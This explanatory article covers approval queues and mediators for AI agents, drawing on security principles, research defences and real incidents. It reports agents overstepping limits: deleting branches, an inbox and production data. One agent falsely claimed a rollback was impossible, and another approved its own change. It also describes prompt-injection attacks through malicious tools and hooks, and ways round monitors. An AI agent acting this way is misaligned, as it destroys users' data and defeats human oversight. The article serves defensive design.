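# Approval queues for AI agents and how they fail under high volume

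## How an approval queue works

An approval queue holds the actions an AI agent proposes until a person, or a program standing in for one, approves or rejects them. The queue may be a single yes-or-no prompt on a programmer's screen or a shared list that a team works through all day. This control is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 included approval during the run.

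There is no single agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as software that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. This description covers most current systems. An agent is usually built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The model's text takes effect through tools, which are functions for actions such as running a command, sending an email or deleting a file. Each request to use a tool is a tool call.

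Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model calls a tool by emitting a structured request with the tool's name and a set of arguments. Other software then runs the operation and returns the result. Approval is possible because the request and its execution are separate steps. The mediator is whatever sits between those steps and has the authority, which the agent lacks, to release or refuse the request. The reviewer is whoever makes that decision, or an automated reviewer if a second model makes it.

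### Why people want some actions held

Holding an action for approval takes time, which agents are supposed to save. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agentic systems as intended to run without continuous human intervention. Organisations therefore tend to reserve approval for actions that they cannot undo, or that affect other people, money or production systems (the live systems on which a business and its customers depend). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives payments, deletions and external communications as examples. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by reversibility and by the damage a wrong one would do. A wrong edit to a file under version control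 is easy to reverse and would do little damage, since the programmer can restore the old text.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. One agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, against a production database. Both agents were pursuing the user's task but went further than the user intended, which is known as overreach. Anthropic names three other causes of dangerous actions: an honest mistake about what the action will affect, instructions that an attacker has planted in something the agent reads (prompt injection), and a model with goals of its own. A reviewer who refuses the action stops it in all four cases and doesn't need to know the cause.

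Developers who use coding agents broadly want such stops. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 of them, in which 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. When asked where an agent should check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. The survey used a convenience sample, so the percentages describe only these respondents.

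Standards also support human approval but leave some design decisions to developers. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, says that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, that word marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the protocol leaves the form of user interaction to application developers. According to CyberScoop, the Australian-led guidance calls for a human to sign off on high-impact actions and for the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

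### The life of a held action

In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control program git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines, while the team's remote branches sit on a shared server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete whatever matched. The user may have meant only the local branches. In an approval queue, the command would go through six stages.

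The first is the proposal, in which the model writes a tool call with the delete command as its argument. No branches have been deleted yet.

The mediator then compares the call with its standing rules, which someone has set in advance for whole classes of actions. In what Huang and Zhou call an approval gate, deny rules come first and block unconditionally, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a human. Listing the branches changes nothing and would normally pass. But the default rules of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, class deleting remote branches as destructive, along with rewriting remote history. The mediator therefore holds the call and escalates it, which means sending it to a reviewer instead of running or blocking it by rule.

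An approval queue also has to pause the work without losing the agent's place. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for company systems in which the system saves a snapshot of the tool's name, its parameters, the items those parameters refer to and a risk assessment. It then sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that chain of work. The agent receives a reference number for the pending request and can work on other tasks. The toolkit in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* also pauses the run and lets the developer resume it from the same saved state. LangChain notes that its own framework writes the saved state to a database, so a pause can last for minutes, hours or days.

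At the display stage, the reviewer sees an approval request, which is the held action plus whatever the system shows about it. This can be very little. In one option from *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the reviewer sees the function name and its parameter values and answers yes or no. For the branches, the reviewer would see a delete command and a pattern, and could not tell from these which branches match or whose work is on them. AWS also advises showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences.

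The reviewer then approves or refuses the action. Many systems also let the reviewer edit it, for example by narrowing the command to three named branches. If nobody answers before a timeout, a queue that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open runs it. For unanswered requests, AWS recommends going to a second reviewer or to management, or else falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action.

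After approval, the mediator resumes from the snapshot, so the command that runs is the one the reviewer saw. If the agent could rebuild its pattern after the approval, it could delete branches the reviewer never approved for deletion. The snapshot does not freeze the repository, however, and a colleague may have added new work to one of the branches during a three-day wait. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the denial with the reason and can propose something smaller, such as deleting the local copies.

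The last stage is the record. AWS recommends that it include the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The two times show how long the request waited for an answer, but not how much of that wait the reviewer spent reading.

### Approval and its neighbours

Several other controls go by similar names, and the deletion of the branches comes out differently under each.

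Authorization sets the limits of what an agent may do before any task begins, as when a team gives its agent read-only access to the shared server. But a permission covers good and bad uses alike. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Approval adds a decision about a particular use at the time the agent proposes it.

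Monitoring means watching the agent while it acts. An observer who sees the delete command might stop the agent before it reaches a second repository, but the first repository's branches are already deleted. Auditing happens later, when someone reads the log the next morning, finds out what happened and perhaps restores the branches from a colleague's machine. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed, and only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

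A human "on the loop" can interrupt the agent, but the agent does not wait for an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier of this kind, in which the user gets a notice and a short window, for example 30 seconds, to cancel before the action becomes final. If the user is at lunch and doesn't respond, the agent deletes the branches, whereas an approval queue would keep them. An approval queue that fails open is therefore an on-the-loop arrangement with a longer window.

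Products usually combine these controls. Of the 21 systems Wang and colleagues studied, 16 limited scope, for example to permitted directories or networks, 15 had approval during the run, and 14 had policies written in advance. IMDA treats access controls, human approvals, and logging and monitoring as separate parts of an agent. It also ranks human involvement in four levels: a person approves every action, approves at significant steps, approves only at critical steps, or at most audits afterwards. The same agent can sit at different levels for different actions.

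### One user's prompt and a shared queue

The person who gave the agent its task is often the person who approves its actions. In its manual mode, for example, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. AWS recommends this pattern for interactive applications in which the end user is also the approver. For cases where reviewing is a separate job, AWS describes a workflow that pauses and sends a message with a token to an approval application, where a designated reviewer decides. The application holds the credentials needed to resume the workflow, so the reviewer never operates it directly.

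The two arrangements differ in what the reviewer knows. The user who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether that meant the local ones. A reviewer on a shared queue did not see the conversation and relies on what the request shows. That reviewer may know more about the server, though, and has less stake in finishing the task quickly.

Prompts that pause a session and shared queues also behave differently as volume rises. A prompt that pauses the session limits the backlog, because the agent can't make another request until the user answers, though a user with six sessions open effectively has a small shared queue. When many agents submit to one list and continue other work while they wait, the list can grow for as long as requests arrive faster than reviewers decide them.

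### Three rates

Three measures describe how a reviewer handles requests. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses or, if the reviewer is automated, escalates to a person. Suppose two reviewers receive the same 100 requests, of which 4 are dangerous and 96 are harmless.

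| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 of 96 | 3 of 96 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | about 1% | about 3% |

Both reviewers approve 96 requests, but B lets through three times as many dangerous actions as A. A manager who looked only at the approval rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. A high approval rate is expected when most requests are harmless, so it is weak evidence of carelessness on its own.

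The approval rate can be calculated directly from the logs. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so testers are usually shown some planted ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. These two figures shouldn't be combined in a table like the one above, because the first describes customers doing their own work and the second describes testers in an artificial environment. Engineers often report the miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, which is the percentage of dangerous actions a reviewer fails to catch. A reviewer with a catch rate of 83% has a miss rate of 17%.

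### Three assumptions

Relying on an approval queue for safety assumes that dangerous actions reach it. A reviewer's catch rate covers only the actions that do. Suppose agents attempt 20 dangerous actions in a month and 8 of them auto-execute, meaning they run without a decision on that particular action because an allow rule happens to cover them. Reviewer A, with a catch rate of 75%, stops 9 of the remaining 12. That is 45% of the total, and even perfect judgement would stop only 60%. Some designs let actions bypass the mediator altogether, which has the same effect.

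An approval queue also assumes that reviewers have time to decide. Wang and colleagues note that one instruction to a coding agent, such as refactoring a login module, can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, shell command or outside call. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. If a reviewer doesn't decide before the time limit, the timeout rule determines the outcome.

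Finally, the reviewer has to make a good decision, which takes both attention and knowledge. Attention tends to decline as requests accumulate, an effect known as approval fatigue. A reviewer who reads the branch-deletion command carefully could still approve a mistake, because the right answer depends on whether the user meant to include the remote copies and whether anyone is still working on them. The user knows the first and a colleague may know the second, but the request may reach only one of them.

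## What the mediator must control

An approval queue can only hold the actions that reach it, so its value depends first on what the mediator controls. Security engineers worked on a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the main threat as a malicious user who has legitimate access to the machine and can run programs on it. An AI agent with a command line has the same kind of access, even if nobody means any harm.

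### The reference monitor

Anderson's reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The system must always invoke the check. Anderson reasoned that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. He applied this to the HIS 635, a computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. By the same reasoning, a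 rule that lets an agent run any Python script without review makes every such script part of what the user has to trust.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply complete mediation to language-model agents and stress that each attempt must be checked, not just the first.

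A component mediates a class of an agent's effects, such as deleted branches or sent emails, if no effect of that class occurs until the component releases it, and if the agent can neither release the effect itself nor alter the component. The definition doesn't require the component to make good decisions. Nobody can verify a human reviewer or a language model in Anderson's sense, but the part that holds actions until they are released can be small enough to check.

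### The right the agent lacks

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple machine in which one bit in the processor marks whether the supervisor program is running. The bit must be on for a program to change which memory it may use. A user's program can switch the bit on, but the same instruction transfers control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point, so the user's program never runs with the bit on.

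A mediator can control an agent's actions in two ways. It can hold the credentials, so that the agent has no password for the mail server, for example, and the mediator logs in after an approval. Or it can control the execution path, with the agent running in a closed environment whose only exit is through the mediator. The agent may then know the password, but can't use it until the mediator forwards the request.

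UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes an incident from July 2025. SaaStr was building an application with an agent on the Replit platform and had repeatedly told it that the code was frozen. On the ninth day, the agent ran a destructive migration on the production database and wiped live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. A single credential gave access to both the development and production databases, and the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. If the agent had held only a development credential, the command could not have reached the production data.

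### Where the mediator can sit

A mediator at the tool call receives the tool's name and arguments. This suits human reviewers, since a person can judge a request to send a particular text to a particular address. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a mediator as a proxy between the agent and its tool server. A model labels each tool's likely consequences, such as deleting or spending, based on its name, description and input format. The proxy then allows, holds or blocks calls according to the user's rules. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's label for the main action matched the human annotators' label 90% of the time. But the annotators had read the same descriptions and had not run the tools, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on tools that do something their descriptions leave out.

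Joos and Pradel (2026) tested that situation in *AgentBouncer*. One of their malicious tools, validate_patch, checks a code change as advertised and then silently deletes a system file containing group passwords. Both the call and its output look harmless. Drift, a defence that compares each tool call with a plan, stopped none of the 85 attacks that used a malicious tool. Another defence, which used the classifier Llama Guard to judge tool calls, stopped most of the attacks. But it also refused about 72% of harmless calls when there was no attack, so the agent finished almost none of its work.

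AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The operating system passes these requests to AgentBouncer and waits for an answer. Fixed rules and remembered decisions settle nearly all of them. For the rest, an automated reviewer weighs how necessary the request is for the task against how safe it looks. Across 340 attacks, 99.4% succeeded with no defence and 10.6% succeeded with AgentBouncer. The agent solved about as many programming tasks as it did without AgentBouncer.

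The comparison with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence, shows why the mediator must check an action before it runs. AgentSentinel watches events on the machine and kills the process if it classifies one of them as unsafe. About a third of the attacks succeeded against it, and in 24 cases the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel had killed the process.

System calls give exact but limited information. When a program adds a line to .bashrc, a file of commands that run whenever a user opens a terminal, the automated reviewer is shown the write but not the line, and 5 of 20 such attacks succeeded. A network connection shows only an address and a port, so Joos and Pradel added a proxy that opens encrypted web traffic. Code that will do harm later, when another system runs it, may look like an ordinary file. There are also far too many system calls for people to read. An average task produced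 about 28,000 decisions, of which the automated reviewer made 7.8. People working at this level could review only the calls that the rules and remembered decisions had not settled.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the mediator outside the agent's machine. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with channels for a project folder, the network and the terminal that carries the user's task. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach the mediator as file operations and network requests, so the agent can't avoid it by choosing another method. This holds even for a fully hostile agent, as long as the virtual machine has no other exit. But the mediator gets no record of which tool produced a request or what role each value played in it. It detects sensitive data by matching text, so it misses data that the agent has encoded.

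If the agent asked to clean up old branches puts the delete command in a script, a mediator at the tool call may see only that the agent is trying to run cleanup.sh. A mediator at the machine's boundary sees the request sent to the team's server, but has to work out from raw web traffic that it is a deletion. Hempel and colleagues regard the two positions as complementary. For an approval queue, that suggests using the tool call to explain the action to the reviewer and the boundary to enforce the decision.

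### Holding an effect while the agent works ahead

A mediator that can only allow or refuse has to decide as soon as the agent proposes an action, when the evidence may not exist yet. Kairos can also defer the decision. It uses rules to refuse actions the operator has forbidden and to release those it can trace to trusted sources and permitted destinations. All other actions wait for a reviewer, either a person or a model, who cannot overturn a refusal made by the rules.

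Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that follows an online guide to set up a repository. An attacker wrote the guide, and one of its steps is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent later commits code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, but the rules block the request. The reviewer uses this evidence to discard the hook, which never reached the real project folder.

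How Kairos holds an effect depends on its type:

- It applies file changes to a copy that only the agent can see.
- It stalls a request that changes something on an outside server, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can go on.
- It cannot postpone a request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a page, so the reviewer decides before the request leaves.

If the reviewer approves, Kairos applies the changes and sends the stalled request. If not, it discards them and any later work held with them. The agent's memory doesn't roll back and may still contain a reply to a message Kairos never sent, so Kairos has to tell the agent about the refusal.

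On AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as without a defence. A version that refused everything it would otherwise have deferred completed only 42.7% and was not measurably safer. These results support deferral more than they support placing Kairos at the boundary, because AgentDojo simulates its tools and has no real boundary. Instead, an adapter turned each tool call into an event for Kairos to judge.

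A language model also made all the deferred decisions in these tests, and human reviewers would be slower. The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open, so the reviewer must decide on that group before the prototype can hold another action. An agent whose reviewer takes an hour to answer could soon be waiting again. Working ahead lowers task success even with a fast reviewer. Among longer, open-ended tasks under attack, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

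### What an approval covers

An approval should release one exact action. UT Austin's slides contrast this with approving a goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone", where the agent works out the targets and recipients as it goes. In the slides' design, the agent first prepares the full action, including the course, the students and the times. The mediator then computes a digest of the action, a short code that changes if any detail changes. It stores the digest with the approver's identity, a 15-minute expiry time and a random number that it accepts only once. If a score changes after the approval, the digests no longer match and the mediator refuses to publish the grades.

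Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a permission language for agents with an even tighter form of approval. The mediator uses up the approval before it runs the tool, and a failed attempt doesn't restore it. A mail server, for example, may report an error after it has sent the message, and an agent that could retry under the old approval might send it twice. The approval also applies to one stored copy of each value, so an agent that regenerates an identical summary has to ask again. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that each approval releases at most one call, assuming that calls run one at a time and all pass through the mediator.

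UT Austin's design checks the facts behind the decision again just before execution to catch changes made during the wait, such as a colleague's new work on one of the old branches. The request could list three branches with the latest commit on each. If any commit had changed, the mediator would stop and prepare a new request.

Tight binding produces more requests. Letting one approval cover similar later actions reduces them, but it can also let a malicious action through without review. In one AgentBouncer run, the automated reviewer allowed a harmless read of processor information and extended the permission to everything under the system directory /sys. A malicious tool later used that permission to read a kernel setting. The setting was hardly secret, and remembered decisions explain only 2 of the 36 successful attacks. But AgentBouncer forgets its decisions at the end of each task,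 because another task may call for a different degree of trust. A permission that lasted for months could be misused for much longer.

### What a refusal covers

When a reviewer refuses an action, it may be unclear whether the refusal applies only to that call or to any call with the same outcome. An agent whose command to delete branches was refused could try to delete the same branches through the server's web interface. If the queue compares only exact calls, it treats this as a new request, and an existing allow rule might let it through without a reviewer seeing it.

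AgentBouncer stores its automated reviewer's refusals for the rest of the task, but applies them only to the same operation on the same resource. Kairos sends the agent a list of the withheld effects, with an instruction to repeat only those the task explicitly requires. The agent may ignore this notice, so the protection comes from the mediator, which also examines the next attempt.

A refusal can cover an outcome only if some rule describes that outcome. This is fairly easy for files, where a fixed AgentBouncer rule that denies writing to a folder covers every file operation that would change anything in it. Agenra does something similar for other actions by having each tool declare its effects, so that one limit on deletions applies to every tool that deletes. The declarations have to be complete, though. In one test, Agenra let through a deletion that a batch tool's declaration had left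 out. An ordinary "deny" button doesn't record which outcome the user wanted to avoid, so someone would have to turn the click into a rule.

### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that she had told her agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox at high speed. Willison reproduces the post and describes its screenshot. The agent, OpenClaw, was running commands on her Mac mini, and the comment on one of them was "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail on its keep list.

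According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox before it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, before running to the computer and killing the processes.

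According to a second-hand account on the website Accuracy, Yue said that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction. Compaction shortens the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can work with.

Whatever the cause, her instruction was part of the text the agent worked from, not a mediator. It could not block deletions, because the agent could run the delete commands itself. The weeks of good behaviour didn't show otherwise. While it waits, an agent that has merely been told to wait looks the same as one that cannot act without approval. Yue's orders to stop had the same weakness because they were also messages to the agent, whereas killing the processes did not require its cooperation. Yan, who cites the case, likewise concludes that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

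IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards admitted violating the instruction and promised not to do it again. The promise did not change its access to the mailbox. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss. A separate program would have held the right to delete and used it only after Yue confirmed.

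### An agent with the approver's login

Separating the right to act from the agent is not enough if the agent can also give the approval. Suppose a company's server accepts changes to production code only after a named engineer approves them on a web page. The engineer's agent, working in the engineer's logged-in browser, proposes a change, opens the page and clicks "approve". No person made the decision, but the server held the change until an approval arrived, and the record shows the right name, the right digest and a time before the expiry.

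This breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that the system identify the source of every request. It also defeats their principle of separation of privilege, under which a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. The second key adds protection only if a different person or program holds it. Shared accounts create similar doubt about who approved what, a problem that also appears in the study of a fintech company discussed under code review.

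Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorization systems tend to record only one identity in a chain of delegation, even when a person instructs one agent, which instructs another, which calls a tool. Tallam proposes that each request carry the whole chain and that each link have less authority than the one before. The engineer could then delegate the right to propose changes and keep the right to approve them. This works if the agent identifies itself as an agent rather than using the engineer's open session, which would leave the server with no chain to examine.

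Agenra's rules forbid the agent from issuing approvals, but its Python implementation relies on the agent not running arbitrary code in the same process. A more robust design would require something the agent cannot operate, such as a physical security key that the engineer must touch for each approval. A confirmation code sent by email would not help if the agent can read the engineer's email.

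## Which actions run without review

A mediator that controls every action still doesn't send every action to a reviewer. Whoever sets up the queue allows some actions in advance, often for good reason, since nobody wants to approve every folder listing. That person decides about many actions at once, before seeing any of them, instead of judging each one. In a few cases, actions run without anyone having decided to allow them.

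### Standing rules

According to Anthropic, Claude Code sorts its standing rules into deny, ask and allow. It checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a team denies every command to its Amazon cloud account, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect. Organisations that build their own agents on the same software can add hooks, small programs that run before each tool call. A hook can block a call, but Anthropic notes that a hook's "allow" doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

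Docker's *Permissions* documentation describes a different order, with allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a team allows all git commands but adds a rule to ask before deleting remote branches. Claude Code would ask, because it checks ask rules first. Under Docker's order, the general allow rule would match first, and the agent could delete the branches without asking.

In every mode, Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder or searching a file, without asking, and no rule is needed to allow them. Users have to add a rule if they want a prompt for one of these commands. The commands can't delete a branch, but reading can still do harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't undo reading a secret.

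An allow rule can also cover far more than its author intended, because it matches the text of a command and not its effect. A rule that allows Python, for example, also allows scripts that delete files or send email. AWS advises tying any lasting permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It says teams should not issue wildcard permissions, which approve every future operation of a type, because they remove human oversight from all of those operations.

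### Inside a sandbox

A sandbox permits actions according to what they can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an auto-allow option that lets shell commands run without a prompt as long as they stay inside the sandbox. By default, these commands can write only to the project folder, and the first connection to any new internet domain triggers a prompt. Deny rules still apply, and deleting the home directory or another critical location still triggers a prompt. The operating system enforces the boundary on the running process, so it holds even if a command does more than its name suggests.

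Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The announcement calls the reduction safe but gives no count of harmful actions before and after sandboxing.

Nobody reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox, which includes the project folder, where users usually keep the work they care about most. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files from within a sandbox. Claude Code's default sandbox also lets commands read almost the whole computer, including the files where programmers keep cloud passwords and login keys, unless someone blocks access to those files.

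If the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change this so that Claude Code refuses to start. Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox if the sandbox caused it to fail. The retry goes through the ordinary permission rules and usually prompts the user, but Anthropic notes that an existing allow rule can approve it without a prompt. A strict setting turns these retries off.

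### One answer for many actions

Many standing rules begin as a click. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, one of the options is to approve and not ask again for commands that start the same way. The two kinds of "don't ask again" last for very different times:

- For a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule in the project's settings, where it applies to every future session in that repository.
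- For a file change, the approval ends with the session.

A click on a compound command, which chains several commands together, can save up to five rules. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rules would allow, so the user can at least see the scope.

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that shows how the scope of an approval can grow. The agent had written a dense script to replace one word in one file outside the project. The prompt included an option to allow "sed -i", a command that rewrites files in place, without further prompts. A user who chose that option to get one word changed would have approved a general way of editing files.

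According to AWS, permissions of this kind require human judgement when they are granted, not when the agent acts. A programmer who grants one in March, during a small experiment, has also decided for a session in November, when the repository may hold something more valuable. AWS suggests asking again at set intervals for riskier operations and excluding the riskiest from such permissions altogether. AgentBouncer applies a stricter version of this idea and discards its decisions at the end of each task.

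Session-wide approvals expire sooner but can be broad while they last. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the agent create and change files in the working folder without asking. Despite its name, it also covers common commands for moving and deleting files there. It suits someone who plans to review all the changes afterwards in an editor. Reviewing afterwards is often enough for files under version control, but a deleted file that was never committed may be impossible to recover.

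Batch approval covers a group of actions with one decision. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan before it edits anything. The user can approve the plan and still review each edit, or approve it and let the session continue in a mode with fewer prompts. With the second option, the user has approved a description of the work, and the agent chooses the commands later. Users seem to engage with plans, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be ordinary disagreements about design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

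Zhong and colleagues instead leave the batch decision until the end. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work freely but holds its changes until the user has seen and accepted the combined result. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS also prompts the user before allowing sensitive reads, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed fewer answers from the user. In 11 more tasks, which had hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, it left harmful changes that looked consistent with the task. YoloFS still held these for the user to reject, but the user would have to spot what the agent had missed.

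### Modes without prompts

Claude Code's bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks. Explicit deny and ask rules still apply, and the agent must still ask before deleting the home directory or another critical location, although users can turn off that prompt too. Anthropic says to use the mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the user's computer, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access.

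If a project's own settings files select bypass mode, the setting has no effect and the session starts in manual mode. Otherwise, a programmer who downloaded someone else's project could lose the approval prompts without choosing to. Administrators can forbid bypass mode for a whole organisation.

A setting that someone changes for one job may stay changed for the next. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

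Auto mode, the default for new interactive Claude Code sessions on most plans since August 2026, sends only some actions to an automated reviewer. Most reads, and edits to ordinary files in the working folder, run without approval from a person or a model.

### Unattended runs and emergency access

Some agents run when nobody is available to approve their actions, such as a nightly job that updates software packages. Current versions of Claude Code start such runs in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and refuse any call that would need approval. A separate mode, "don't ask", is designed to run what the rules already allow and refuse anything that would otherwise prompt for approval.

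These defaults fail closed, but the job may not finish. Developers usually fix this by adding allow rules or choosing a more permissive mode, which means they decide beforehand what the agent may do overnight. This can work well for a package update that runs the same commands every night, but it works less well for an open-ended instruction such as "fix whatever is failing", because the developer can't predict what the agent will propose.

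Emergency access is an older exception to advance review. Many organisations keep a powerful account, often called a break-glass account, for outages when nobody can reach the normal approver. An engineer can use it without waiting for approval, and someone checks the log afterwards. If an agent works under the same account, an exemption meant to rely on an engineer's judgement also covers every command the agent issues, and it may issue hundreds before anyone checks the log. Giving the agent its own login without emergency rights avoids this.

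### How common these settings are

Anthropic published usage figures for Claude Code in August 2026 to support its case for making auto mode the default. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same in practice. If those percentages also refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had one broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

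Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both people who once turned off a prompt about running tests and people who work without prompts every day. A better indication of the second group is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. However, a few heavy users could account for much of that 25%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran in an isolated environment.

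Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 agent products and came mostly from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its output.

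Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. The researchers attribute these cases to users who accepted the risk of running without prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. Another 31 reports involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough to decide. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds little risk, because the reports come from many products and a longer period, and people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than an uneventful session. To estimate the added risk, a researcher would need the number of sessions with and without prompts, and the amount of harm in each group. The study shows that auto-approval was involved in many real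 losses, but it can't show how many of them a prompt would have prevented, since the user might have approved the action anyway.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

An agent on someone's computer normally runs with that person's permissions. If the person can change a production system, the agent can too, without any allow rule or special mode. A dispute over a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, centred on permissions of this kind.

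The *Financial Times* reported the event in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee from the same report, who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

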